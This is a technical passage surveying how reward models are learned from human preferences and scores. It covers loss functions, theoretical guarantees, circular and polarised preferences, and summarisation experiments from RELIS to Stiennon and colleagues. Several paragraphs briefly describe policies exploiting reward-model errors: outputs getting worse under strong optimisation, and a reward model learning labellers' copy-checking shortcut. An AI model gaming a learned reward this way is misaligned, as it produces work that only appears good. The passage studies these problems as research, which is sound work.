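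Sun and colleagues prove that a reward can be learned from such sparse comparisons. They assume that the embedding is given, that the true reward changes smoothly with the embedding, and that raters are rarely close to certain about a pair. They also assume a neural network of suitable size, trained to nearly the lowest possible loss. As the number of comparisons grows, the network's preference probabilities then approach the true ones. Across most of the embedding space, its reward differences also approach the true ones, so the reward is correct up to an added constant.

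This result describes the limit of many comparisons, and the rate of improvement falls sharply as the embedding gets longer. The main term in the bound shrinks in proportion to the number of comparisons raised to the power −a/(a + d), where d is the length of the embedding and a depends mostly on how smooth the reward is. If a is 2 and d is 2,000, a million times as many comparisons would reduce that term by only about 1.4%. Reward models do much better than this in practice, presumably because quality depends on only a few directions in the embedding, but the theorem doesn't establish that it does.

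The proof also shows why reward differences are hard to estimate from very uneven pairs, where one response almost always wins. Near a win probability of 0.5, a small error in the estimated probability causes an error about four times as large in the reward difference. Near 0.99, the resulting error is about 100 times as large. For such pairs, the data can't distinguish a large reward difference from a much larger one.

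### Other losses for the same pair

A learner that only needs the right order can use a simpler loss. *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* compares RankNet's loss with that of RankSVM, an earlier method for search, which uses the hinge

L = max(0, 1 − d).

The hinge loss penalises a pair until the winner's score is at least 1 point higher than the loser's, and is zero from then on. It does not model how often raters would prefer the winner. The required lead of 1 is arbitrary because a learner can usually reach it by scaling up all its weights, so in practice the loss is combined with a penalty on large weights.

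Gao and colleagues also tried a version that they credit to Agarwal and Collins (2010). It replaces the fixed lead of 1 with the gap g between the two outputs in the oracle's ranking:

L = max(0, g − d).

The loss now penalises confusing the best summary with the worst much more than confusing two that are adjacent in rank. It requires the oracle's ranks as well as its preferences, so it can't be used when raters have only compared pairs. Gao and colleagues describe it as a mix of pointwise and pairwise learning.

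Raters can supply some of the missing information by saying how strongly they prefer the winner. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators chose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better", which count as strengths m of 1, 2 and 3. One way to use the strength is to subtract it as a margin inside the Bradley-Terry loss, a method that Wang and colleagues credit to Touvron and others (2023):

L = log(1 + e^−(d − m)).

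Wang and colleagues propose multiplying the whole loss by the strength instead:

L = m · log(1 + e^−d).

A "much better" label then has the same effect as including the pair three times in the data. The margin loss instead requires a larger reward gap for stronger preferences, so the strength scale has to be in suitable units for setting that gap.

The table applies all five losses to the earlier pair, with rewards of 1.2 for the winner and 0.4 for the loser.

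| Loss | Label used besides the winner | Value | Force on each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry, RankNet) | none | 0.371 | 0.31 |
| Hinge | none | 0.2 | 1 |
| Rank-gap hinge | true rank gap of 3 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | margin of 1 | 0.798 | 0.55 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | strength of 2 | 0.742 | 0.62 |

The loss values are on different scales, so a lower one doesn't indicate a better loss, and the forces are more informative. The hinge loss pushes this pair apart three times as hard as the logistic loss, but its force would fall to zero if the gap grew from 0.8 to 1. The last two rows use different strengths. If both used a strength of 2, the margin loss would be 1.463 with a force of 0.77, so it would push this pair apart harder than the scaled loss.

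Wang and colleagues compared the three Bradley-Terry losses by training the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with each. They tested the results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the reward model must give the better of two responses a higher reward. The plain and margin versions both scored 91.5%, and the scaled version scored 92.7%. When training started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings, the plain version scored 92.7%, the margin version 93.0% and the scaled version 93.7%. The scaled loss therefore led by 1.2 points in the first comparison and 0.7 in the second, but in the first the plain loss beat it by almost two points on mathematics and coding. One base model and one benchmark are not enough to show that scaling is generally better.

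### Is the order enough?

If a program generates 500 responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, only the order of the rewards matters. Doubling every reward, or applying any other transformation that keeps the order, leads to the same choice. Sun and colleagues call a reward order-consistent if, for any two outputs, it ranks the one with the higher true utility first. They argue that a reward model only needs to be order-consistent for such uses, although training a policy by reinforcement learning can also depend on the rewards' exact values.

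Nobody can observe the true order, so order consistency has to be learned from noisy labels. Sun and colleagues assume that raters are right at least half the time, and more often when the true difference is larger. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are special cases of this assumption. Under it, they prove that a reward that agrees with the labels almost all the time must also agree with the true order most of the time.

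The guarantee is limited because, even in its loosest form, it requires the reward to agree with more than 85% of labels on average, including labels outside the training set. In one of Sun and colleagues' numerical examples, raters label only 67.5% of pairs correctly. Even a perfect reward would agree with only that share of labels, so the theorem would not apply.

As a practical method, they propose splitting each comparison into two separate training examples, one output labeled "won" and the other labeled "lost". An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from a single prompt and response, and its score before conversion to a probability serves as the reward. The classifier estimates how likely an output is to win against a typical opponent, rather than against a particular one.

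For the pair with rewards 1.2 and 0.4, the classifier's loss is

log(1 + e^−1.2) + log(1 + e^0.4) = 0.263 + 0.913 = 1.176.

The classifier's loss is always larger than the Bradley-Terry loss for the same rewards, so making it small makes the Bradley-Terry loss small too. But the classifier's loss also depends on the level of the rewards. Subtracting 0.8 from both rewards would leave the Bradley-Terry loss at 0.371 and reduce the classifier's loss to 1.026.

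This approach works with any standard classifier, including decision trees, which don't fit easily into the paired design. The risk depends on how the pairs were formed. If a dataset mostly matched excellent responses against each other, half of them would be labeled "lost", and the classifier would have no information about how strong their opponents were.

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs. They used six language models (three open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, each with and without fine-tuning) and two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They used existing reward models as the raters, with added errors. To test each learned reward, they generated 500 responses to a prompt, picked the one it scored highest, and measured how much that choice improved the score from the reward model used as the rater.

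The classifier generally did better than Bradley-Terry, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. It improved relative to Bradley-Terry as the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 38%. At a fixed noise setting, it did better across training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. In some runs, the simulated raters compared responses to different prompts, which both methods allow.

The result is surprising because the simulated raters' errors followed the logistic curve exactly. Bradley-Terry was therefore the correct model of these raters, apart from a constant scale, yet it did worse than the classifier when the labels were noisy. A correct model can do worse than a simpler one on limited data, so the experiments are reasonable evidence for the classifier under those conditions. They don't show how it would do with human raters, whose errors may have a different pattern, and the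 number of runs doesn't help because all of them used the same kind of simulated rater. The researchers also kept the embeddings fixed and trained only a small model on top, whereas developers often retrain the whole language model.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C about 69% of the time, because the two reward differences add up. Real preferences may not follow this pattern. People might prefer A to B for its clarity, B to C for its detail, and C to A for its tone. No assignment of a single reward to each output can match all three preferences. If each preference has a 70% majority and raters see each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three outputs the same reward and predicts 50% for every comparison.

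Sun and colleagues cite Munos and others (2023) for this objection and for the further point that the output with the highest fitted score may not be the one people would choose over the alternatives. This can happen even when preferences don't form a circle. Suppose A is a summary in bullet points, while B and C are in prose. Suppose also that 55% of readers prefer bullet points to any prose, the other 45% prefer any prose to bullet points, and 95% of all readers prefer B to C. A majority then prefers A to each of the others. But if raters see each pair equally often, the fitted rewards are about 0.44 for B, 0 for A and −0.89 for C, so a policy that maximises the reward will produce B.

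One reply is that B is a reasonable choice, because it wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A wins only 55%. When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry always ranks outputs by total wins. The reply is weaker when the numbers of comparisons are unequal, because the ranking then depends on which pairs the developers happened to collect as well as on what people prefer. If nobody had compared B with C, for example, A would have come first.

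Another reply is that circles in the data (A over B, B over C, C over A) are often noise. If raters choose at random between equally good outputs, a quarter of triples will form a circle on average. RankNet can train on such contradictory pairs, and minimizing its loss gives scores that compromise between them. Distinguishing a real circle from random errors takes repeated votes on the same three outputs, which datasets that compare each output only once don't have.

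Sun and colleagues say they aim to find the assumptions under which the Bradley-Terry model is right, whereas earlier critics looked for cases in which it fails. They don't claim that preferences are always consistent.

A model can represent circular preferences if it takes two outputs and returns the probability that the first wins. But ranking many candidates then requires comparing every pair, and Burges and colleagues rejected this design for search because it would be too slow for many applications. The model also can't give the policy a reward for a single output. When preferences form a circle, no output is best, so developers have to choose a different training goal, such as producing outputs that usually beat those of another policy.

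### When groups of raters want different things

The readers in the bullet-point example belong to two groups with different tastes. Each reader is consistent, and the inconsistency comes from pooling their votes. Bradley-Terry can handle disagreement between raters, since it treats their personal biases as the source of randomness. It has difficulty when the same people favor the same kind of output across many pairs, because their biases then depend on features of the outputs and the noise varies between comparisons.

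*Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (Nagpal, 2025) identifies the assumption that fails. It shows that Bradley-Terry has the same mathematical form as the Cox model, which medical statisticians use to study survival times. Nagpal replaces the survival time with an output's utility to a rater, such as a grade from 1 to 5. An output's hazard at grade g is the share of raters who would give it exactly g, among those who would give it at least g. Bradley-Terry assumes that the ratio of two outputs' hazards is the same at every grade.

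A controversial output breaks this rule. Suppose half of all raters would give response A a 1 and the other half a 5, while the grades for response B are 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% from lowest to highest. A's hazard is five times B's at grade 1 (0.5 versus 0.1), but at grade 3 A's hazard is 0 and B's is 0.57. If each rater's grades for the two responses are independent, and raters split ties evenly, each response wins half the comparisons. Both therefore get the same reward, although half of the raters would give A the lowest possible grade. Averaging the grades wouldn't distinguish the responses either, since both average 3.

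Nagpal concludes that preference models will probably misjudge people's views on polarising topics, but reports no experiment measuring the size of the error. As a partial remedy, the paper suggests having some raters also give absolute scores. A standard technique from survival analysis can combine these scores with the preferences to estimate the full distribution of scores for each output. Developers could then see that A is controversial and B is mediocre, but they would still have to decide which one the policy should produce.

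A more common response is to remove pairs on which raters disagree. Wang and colleagues collected judgements from three to five annotators for most pairs and kept the three most similar judgements for each. They dropped the 10% of tasks on which those three still differed widely, and then the pairs whose average judgement was zero, which made up 22% of the samples. Agreement, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the first two steps and to 0.878 after the third. A rise was almost inevitable, because the procedure removes disagreement. This filtering makes sense if the disagreements are mistakes, but if they reflect real differences in taste, the reward model learns nothing from the cases where those differences matter.

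Developers can also fit a separate reward for each group, or give the reward function information about the rater. Either way, they need to know each rater's group and collect enough labels from every group. If the policy must produce one output for everyone, they also need a rule for weighing the groups against each other. If 60% of raters prefer one response and 40% prefer another, a single reward fitted to their pooled labels differs by only 0.41 between the two responses, but a policy that maximises this reward produces the majority's choice every time.

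## Training a policy on the learned reward: the guarantee and the summarisation experiments

A fitted reward only scores summaries. To get a program that writes good ones, developers still have to train a policy on the reward, and any mistakes in the reward will affect what the policy learns.

### One reward for all inputs, a new policy for each

Reinforcement learning suits summarisation because the quality of a summary depends on how its sentences work together. Mollá (2017) points out in *Towards the Use of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Global Policy* that labels for individual sentences often don't match the score of the finished summary. A reinforcement learner can use the final score to guide each choice of sentence.

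Before RELIS, summarisers that used reinforcement learning trained a policy in one of two ways. Most trained a single policy on many sets of articles, with ROUGE as the reward, and then applied it to new articles. Gao and colleagues call this cross-input learning. It is slow because the policy has to learn to choose among billions of possible summaries for any set of articles. Input-specific learning instead trains a policy on the one set of articles that needs a summary and discards the policy afterwards. The search is much smaller, but ROUGE can't score summaries of new articles, so earlier input-specific systems used hand-written formulas as the reward.

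RELIS combines the two. It learns one reward function from many sets of articles, then uses that function to train a new policy for each new set. The policy's training works as follows:

1. The program builds a draft sentence by sentence, as described earlier. If it stops within the length limit, it receives the learned rank of its summary as a reward. If the draft gets too long, the attempt ends with a negative reward. All other steps earn nothing.
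2. After each attempt, the program updates its estimate of how promising each draft was. RELIS uses temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for one draft towards the estimate for the next draft, and the estimate for the last draft towards the reward.
3. After many attempts, the program outputs the summary that its policy now favours.

Ghodratnama and Zakershahrak kept this division of labour in SumRecom but narrowed the search first. The user indicates which concepts matter more, and the system then builds a pool of candidate summaries that contain the preferred concepts.

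### The guarantee

Gao and colleagues prove that if the learned ranking is nearly right and the policy is nearly optimal, the summaries will be nearly the best available. For an input with N permissible outputs, ranked as before so that the best has rank N, let σ*(y) be the true rank of output y and σ̂(y) its learned rank.

A ranking method is *ε-convergent* if it misplaces no output by more than ε ranks:

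max |σ̂(y) − σ*(y)| ≤ ε, over all permissible outputs y.

A reinforcement learner is *δ-convergent* if its expected reward comes within δ of the highest possible expected reward as the number of attempts grows without limit.

The theorem combines the two. If the ranking is ε-convergent, the learner is δ-convergent and the policy never produces an illegal output, then in the limit

expected true rank of the policy's output ≥ N − ε − δ.

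The proof takes four steps:

1. Some output has the top learned rank, N. The best possible policy for the learned reward always produces it, so the highest possible expected reward is N.
2. The trained policy comes within δ of this, so the expected *learned* rank of its output is at least N − δ.
3. No output's learned rank exceeds its true rank by more than ε. This also holds on average over the outputs the policy produces, so their expected learned rank is at most their expected true rank plus ε.
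4. Steps 2 and 3 together put the expected true rank at N − δ − ε or higher.

Take the five outputs A to E again, with a learned order that swaps the top two:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rank | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Learned rank | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The largest error is one rank, so ε is 1. A perfect learner has a δ of 0 and always produces B, whose true rank is 4. The theorem guarantees at least 5 − 1 − 0 = 4, so the bound is exact here. Suppose an imperfect learner produces B 80% of the time and C 20% of the time. Its expected learned rank is 4.6, so δ is 0.4. The theorem then guarantees an expected true rank of at least 3.6, and the actual value is 3.8.

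The result is useful because the two errors add rather than multiply. If the ranking error is small for every output, the policy can't exploit it to cause a large loss.

### How much the guarantee promises

Every ranking method is ε-convergent for some ε, since no rank can be wrong by more than N − 1, so the theorem is informative only when ε is small compared with N. This is a very demanding condition, because ε is the worst-case error in rank over all the candidates, and there can be 60 billion candidates for a five-sentence summary.

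A high score on a standard measure of agreement doesn't rule out this worst case. Suppose a learned reward ranks 3,000 summaries correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. The Spearman correlation is still 0.998, but ε is 2,999, and a policy that maximises the reward will produce the worst summary every time.

On new articles, RELIS reached correlations of about 0.6, which sets a lower limit on ε but no upper limit. By the formula for Spearman correlation, a value of 0.6 corresponds to a root-mean-square displacement of about 26% of the length of the list, so at least one summary must be out of place by at least that much. Even in the most favourable case, the theorem therefore guarantees only a summary better than about 74% of the candidates, while a random choice would beat half of them on average.

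The actual summary may be much better than this. Step 3 of the proof needs only the average amount by which the learned reward overrates the outputs that the policy produces. Suppose the learned order is B, C, D, E, A, with the best output, A, in last place. Then ε is 4 and the theorem guarantees only a rank of at least 1, which every output has. But the policy produces B, whose true rank is 4, because the reward overrates B by only one place. It would make more sense to measure the error on the trained policy's own outputs, which developers can do by sending a sample of them to the oracle.

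Gao and colleagues address whether ε could be small in practice by arguing that some methods are ε-convergent under realistic conditions. Their example comes from *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2017), which studies how Quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, performs when comparisons are unreliable. Quicksort picks an item at random, compares every other item with it, splits them into a better and a worse group, and repeats this within each group. If the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model and the items' strengths are spaced about evenly on average, one run very probably misplaces no item by more than a constant multiple of λ log n positions, where n is the number of items and λ grows with the noise.

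This strong result doesn't apply to RELIS, because it covers only the items that the algorithm has sorted. Maystre and Grossglauser assume that no features of the items are available, so their method can't rank an output that nobody has compared. Sorting 60 billion candidate summaries would take trillions of comparisons, and a learned reward is meant to avoid asking the oracle about new articles. RELIS learned from random pairs of summaries of other articles. A small ε on new articles is an assumption, and Gao and colleagues report correlations on those articles but don't measure ε.

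There is a similar gap on the learner's side. The guarantee describes the limit of infinitely many attempts, but RELIS trains each policy for about half a minute. One of the convergence proofs that Gao and colleagues cite concerns the linear quadratic regulator, a control theory problem quite unlike choosing sentences. The theorem also treats the learned rank as the reward. Computing that rank exactly would require scoring every candidate, so a working system has to use the learned score or a rank within a sample. A policy that falls slightly short in score could fall far short in rank.

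Finally, ranks don't measure how much quality the policy loses, as the earlier example of the flood summaries illustrates. When there are billions of candidates and many differ by only one unimportant sentence, a reader might not notice a loss of a million ranks. To convert the bound into a loss of quality, we would need to know how the scores are spread.

### How RELIS performed

Because the theorem's guarantee is so weak at these correlations, the case for RELIS depends on its experiments. Gao and colleagues used 139 sets of news articles from the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC) of 2001, 2002 and 2004, each with several human-written summaries. They trained on two years and tested on the third.

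The summarisation experiments compared four losses for fitting the same weighted sum of features to the sampled summaries: squared error, the logistic loss, the hinge and the rank-gap hinge. The differences weren't significant, but the logistic loss did slightly better each time, so it was used for everything else. The comparison used only ROUGE scores, which are always consistent, so it doesn't show how well the losses would work with inconsistent human feedback.

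Gao and colleagues also tried adding features from neural networks, which made the ranking worse. According to them, the networks received only the summary as input, not the articles, so the features couldn't measure whether the summary covered the story.

The table compares the learned reward with three hand-made ones by Spearman correlation with the ROUGE-based ranking on the test articles. ASRL and REAPER are rewards from earlier summarisers, and JS is Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how closely a summary's word frequencies match those of the articles.

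| Reward | DUC 2001 | DUC 2002 | DUC 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRL | 0.176 | 0.131 | 0.145 |
| REAPER | 0.316 | 0.301 | 0.372 |
| JS | 0.549 | 0.525 | 0.570 |
| Learned | 0.601 | 0.560 | 0.617 |

The learned reward is clearly better than the first two but only 0.04 to 0.05 better than JS. It has a similar lead in NDCG for the top 1% of summaries, with 0.73 to 0.80 compared with 0.70 to 0.76 for JS. Training built on JS, the best hand-made reward, because JS is one of the learned reward's features.

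Gao and colleagues then trained policies and scored the finished summaries. Each cell below gives the ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores, from 0 to 100.

| System | DUC 2001 | DUC 2002 | DUC 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTD (one policy for all inputs, trained on the oracle) | 28.74 / 5.95 | 31.63 / 7.09 | 33.57 / 7.96 |
| REAPER (a policy per input, hand-made reward) | 32.43 / 6.84 | 35.03 / 8.11 | 37.22 / 8.64 |
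| SRSum (neural network, no reinforcement learning) | 36.04 / 8.44 | 38.93 / 10.29 | 39.29 / 10.70 |
| RELIS | 34.73 / 8.66 | 37.11 / 9.12 | 39.34 / 10.73 |

REAPER and RELIS train their policies with the same algorithm, so the gap of 2.1 to 2.3 points on ROUGE-1 measures the effect of the better reward. This is the cleanest comparison in the paper. A comparison with a policy trained on JS alone would be more informative, but Gao and colleagues don't report one. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from learning the reward and how much from including a good feature.

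DeepTD came last, although it was the only one of the three reinforcement learners trained on the true oracle. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data, because a policy for all inputs needs far more than the hundred or so sets of articles available. Training on an imperfect reward for the articles being summarised worked better than training on the true reward for other articles.

Gao and colleagues describe RELIS as on par with the best neural summarisers. That is fair for the 2004 articles, where RELIS and SRSum are level. On the 2001 articles RELIS is behind on ROUGE-1 and slightly ahead on ROUGE-2, and on the 2002 articles it is behind by 1.8 points on ROUGE-1 and 1.2 points on ROUGE-2.

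The largest difference was in speed. On an ordinary four-core computer, training took an average of 2 seconds per set of articles for RELIS, 810 seconds for SRSum and 1,560 seconds for DeepTD. But RELIS must train a new policy for each summary, which took 34 seconds, compared with 7 for SRSum and 4 for DeepTD. RELIS therefore saves 808 seconds over SRSum on each set of articles used in training but takes 27 seconds longer on each new summary, so SRSum takes less time overall after about 30 new summaries per set of articles in the training data.

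The study used ROUGE both as the oracle and as the final test. The experiments show that a simple function can approximate ROUGE without reference summaries, well enough to train a policy that scores well on ROUGE. No human read the summaries for the study, so the experiments do not show whether readers would prefer them.

### Replacing ROUGE with human ratings

Later in 2019, three of the RELIS researchers and others took up that question in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019). They used an existing collection of human ratings of summaries for 500 news articles. Each article had five summaries, four from different programs and one from a person. Five crowd workers rated the overall quality of each of the 2,500 summaries on a three-point scale from −1 to 1, and the average rating served as the oracle's score.

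They first checked how well ROUGE agreed with these ratings. ROUGE is fairly reliable for comparing whole systems, because averaging over many articles cancels out its errors. But reinforcement learning requires comparing individual summaries of the same article, and ROUGE did badly at this. The table gives each scorer's Spearman correlation with the ratings and the share of its "good" summaries that people agreed were good, meaning that they had an average rating of at least 0.5 and ranked in the top two of the five.

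| Scorer | Needs a reference summary | Spearman | "Good" picks that people agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | yes | 0.290 | 39% |
| ROUGE-2 | yes | 0.259 | 41% |
| Best other metric by correlation | yes | 0.329 | 42% |
| Learned, squared-error loss | no | 0.487 | 54% |
| Learned, preference loss | no | 0.505 | 56% |

People consider more than half of the summaries that score well on ROUGE to be mediocre or bad. A policy trained on ROUGE therefore spends much of its training imitating such summaries. The mismatch also weakens the RELIS results, which relied on ROUGE throughout.

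The learned reward was a small neural network on top of BERT, a pretrained language model that converts text into lists of numbers. Böhm and colleagues kept BERT fixed because 2,500 summaries were too few to retrain it. For the preference loss, they turned the ratings into pairs and applied the Bradley-Terry formula. The preference loss gave a higher correlation than squared error in all six designs they tried, by 0.007 to 0.059. The choice of text encoder mattered more. With the same preference loss and small network, replacing BERT with older encoders cut the correlation from 0.505 to 0.354 or less.

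Böhm and colleagues then trained two summarisers on the learned reward. One, NeuralTD, follows the RELIS pattern of copying sentences and training a new policy for each article. Five people read its summaries of 30 articles alongside those of two well-regarded systems and rated each summary from 1 to 3. NeuralTD averaged 2.52, Refresh 2.27 and a sentence-copying version of ExtAbsRL 1.66. On ROUGE, however, NeuralTD scored lowest and ExtAbsRL highest. ExtAbsRL wrote longer summaries, which tends to raise ROUGE, and sometimes repeated sentences, which readers disliked.

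This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the three systems also differ in their learning algorithms. NeuralTD also had the advantage of a 0.5-point bonus for each of the article's first three sentences that it chose. The researchers chose this amount by reading summaries produced with different bonuses. News articles usually put the main facts first, so the bonus alone may explain part of the result.

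The other experiment is more convincing. ExtAbsRL normally picks sentences using a ROUGE reward, then rephrases them. Böhm and colleagues replaced the ROUGE reward with the learned one and left the rephrasing unchanged. Three people rated both versions on 20 articles. The average rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20, and the version with the learned reward got the higher rating for 15 articles, against 3 for the original. The number of summaries with repeated content fell from six to two. The sample is small, but the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0057). The two versions are also nearly the same system, although the new one had to stop once its summary was 1.2 times as long as the reference.

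Böhm and colleagues stress that their reward needed only 2,500 rated summaries, while competing systems trained on 287,000 articles with reference summaries. The reward did need less data, but five people rated each summary, for a total of 12,500 judgements. The part of ExtAbsRL that rephrases sentences also still used ordinary supervised learning.

### From summarisers to language models

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) worked on the same idea. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, they describe Böhm's paper as concurrent work, more detailed on news summaries but smaller in scale. They showed people four continuations or summaries of a text, asked them to pick the best, and fitted a reward model to the choices. They then used the reward model to train GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters.

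Unlike RELIS, they trained one policy for all inputs. DeepTD had failed at this for lack of data, but GPT-2 could already generate plausible text about almost anything, so reinforcement learning only had to adjust it. A single policy also produces output immediately, without the half minute of training that RELIS needs for each request.

Ziegler and colleagues added two safeguards, and both deal with the weak point of the RELIS theorem, the learned reward's errors on outputs unlike those that people have judged. One is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π is the policy in training, ρ the starting model and r the learned reward, the policy trains on

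R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

For example, if the new policy is 20 times as likely as the old one to produce some summary, and β is 0.1, the penalty lowers that summary's reward by 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3 points. An unusual output needs a much higher learned reward to become common, so the policy mostly produces outputs similar to those in the training data, where the reward model is more likely to be right.

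The other safeguard is to keep collecting labels as the policy changes. People judged the policy's new outputs, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. People preferred the resulting policy's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time over those from a policy whose reward model was trained only on the starting model's outputs. For simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, the extra labels made no difference.

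Another problem was that the policy, after training on 60,000 human choices, mostly copied whole sentences from the source, though it skipped irrelevant introductions. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers checked accuracy by looking for copied text, in which case the reward model had learned their shortcut. The strength of the three-sentence baseline is also a reason to be cautious about NeuralTD, which earned a bonus for choosing those three sentences.

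A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) put more work into the labels. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their agreement with the researchers, which reached 77%. They fitted a reward model to 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries using the Bradley-Terry loss, then trained policies of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on the learned reward, keeping the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

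People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an ordinary supervised model ten times its size. For the larger policy, the figure was about 65%, even after a correction for its longer summaries. The reward model also worked on news articles, which it had never trained on. Its preferences matched those of labellers on 66.5% of pairs, close to the 66.9% rate at which labellers agreed with one another. Optimising the policy too strongly against the reward model eventually made the summaries worse.

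Labelling took thousands of hours, and reinforcement learning for the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality human-written summaries as a baseline, so their results don't show that comparisons were the best use of the labellers' time.

| | Source of judgements | Reward function | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RELIS | ROUGE | weighted sum of features | new for each input |
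| Böhm and colleagues | ratings of 2,500 summaries | small network on a fixed BERT | one system of each kind |
| Ziegler and colleagues | best-of-four choices, 60,000 for summaries | GPT-2 with a new output layer | one for all inputs |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 comparisons | larger language model with a new output layer | one for all inputs |

Work on RELIS and on language-model training drew on the same search-engine methods and arrived at similar designs, but language-model training does not descend from RELIS. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward model to learning to rank, and name the papers by Böhm and by Ziegler as the most directly related work. They cite RELIS only in a list of systems that optimise automatic metrics.

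OpenAI later applied the approach to general requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) still cites. Recent systems such as ToolRM have kept the central part of the approach, which is to learn a single reward function from judgements of outputs and use it to score responses to any prompt.

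The basis for judging responses has changed more. Much recent work uses rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good answer, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reviews it. Two examples are *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) and *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), which describes its reward model as pointwise, the old term from web search. Both deal with tasks where no program can check the answer, as was the case with summarisation. Generative reward models go further and write out an assessment of the response. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) argues for supervising that evaluation process as well.

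RELIS also trains a new policy for each input, a practice that has largely disappeared from language-model training. The most similar method is best-of-N sampling, in which a fixed policy generates N responses to a prompt and the reward model selects one. Both methods use a reward learned from many inputs to search for a good output for a single input, but best-of-N sampling generates a few extra responses instead of training a policy for half a minute.

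## Scores or preferences: which teach the better reward

People may give one kind of label more consistently while the other kind teaches a better reward, so consistency and reward quality need separate evidence. The loss comparisons in RELIS and by Böhm and colleagues provide evidence on neither, because both turned a single set of scores into pairs and so compared ways of using the same labels. Comparing the labels themselves requires asking people for both scores and preferences.

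### How consistently people give each label

Kreutzer and colleagues had 16 students score 800 machine translations from 1 to 5, and 14 students compare the same translations in 400 pairs, with "no preference" as an option. Both groups judged some items twice. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

| | Scores | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between students | 0.23 | 0.24 |
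| The same, after standardising each student's scores | 0.28 | not applicable |
| The same, after dropping inconsistent students | 0.51 (8 of 16 left) | 0.39 (5 of 14 left) |
| The same, after dropping disputed items instead | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Agreement of students with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Without correction, agreement between students was equally low for scores and preferences. Standardising the scores made agreement on them slightly higher than on preferences, which have no scale to correct. Students repeated their own preferences more consistently than their scores, but with so few students the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.16).

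A later overview, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), uses the figures of 0.51 and 0.39 to argue that people give scores more reliably. These figures are weak evidence, because the researchers chose a separate cut-off for each task, and dropping disputed items instead of students puts preferences slightly ahead. The pairs were also unusually easy to compare, because Kreutzer and colleagues had picked translations of similar length that differed as much as possible on an automatic quality measure.

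The students found comparing a little easier than scoring. On a scale where 10 means very easy, they rated comparing 5.7 on average and scoring 4.8. Those who compared had trouble with pairs that were similar or equally bad. Those who scored had trouble weighing different kinds of error against each other, and with long sentences that had few but serious errors.

### When scores and preferences contradict each other

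Scores and stated preferences often conflict. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), annotators scored single chatbot responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, said which response in a pair was better or that the two were equal. The order implied by the scores matched the stated preference for only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

Most of the mismatches involve ties. In 45% of pairs, one label was a tie and the other had a winner. The labels had opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs. That is still a lot, because it is a third of the roughly 41% of pairs in which both labels had a winner.

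Scores and preferences may differ partly because people disagree with each other, whichever kind of label they give. Bansal and colleagues also compared one annotator's preferences with the majority of three others, counting half a match when only one of the two labels was a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. If we count the same way, scores and preferences agree at 63.1%, while randomly shuffled labels would reach about 56%. The comparison is rough, because a majority of three is steadier than one person's label, but it suggests that switching from scores to preferences changes the result about as much as switching to another annotator.

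The kind of label may also affect which qualities people notice. In one example, annotators who compared two responses chose the denser one because the other seemed dull, while annotators who scored them marked the denser one down because it was dense and didn't follow the instructions. But according to the paper's abstract, annotators tend to give denser responses higher scores, so it's unclear whether there is a general pattern.

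Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on scores and another on preferences. They had too few human labels, so they used labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model. Each reward model picked the best of 64 responses to a question, and people judged its picks against the answers of an older OpenAI model. When the judges compared responses directly, the preference-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time, the score-trained model's 39.2%, and random picks 33.9%. When the judges gave scores instead, the preference-trained model improved on random picks by 4.3 points and the score-trained model by 5.0. With 553 test questions, that 0.7-point difference is well within sampling error.

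The reward learned from preferences therefore did better only when the judges also expressed preferences. There were also more comparisons than scores, 46,500 against 24,600, although nearly half the comparisons were ties and were not used in training. The comparisons cost $600 to collect and the scores $150.

### The translation study: a better reward from scores

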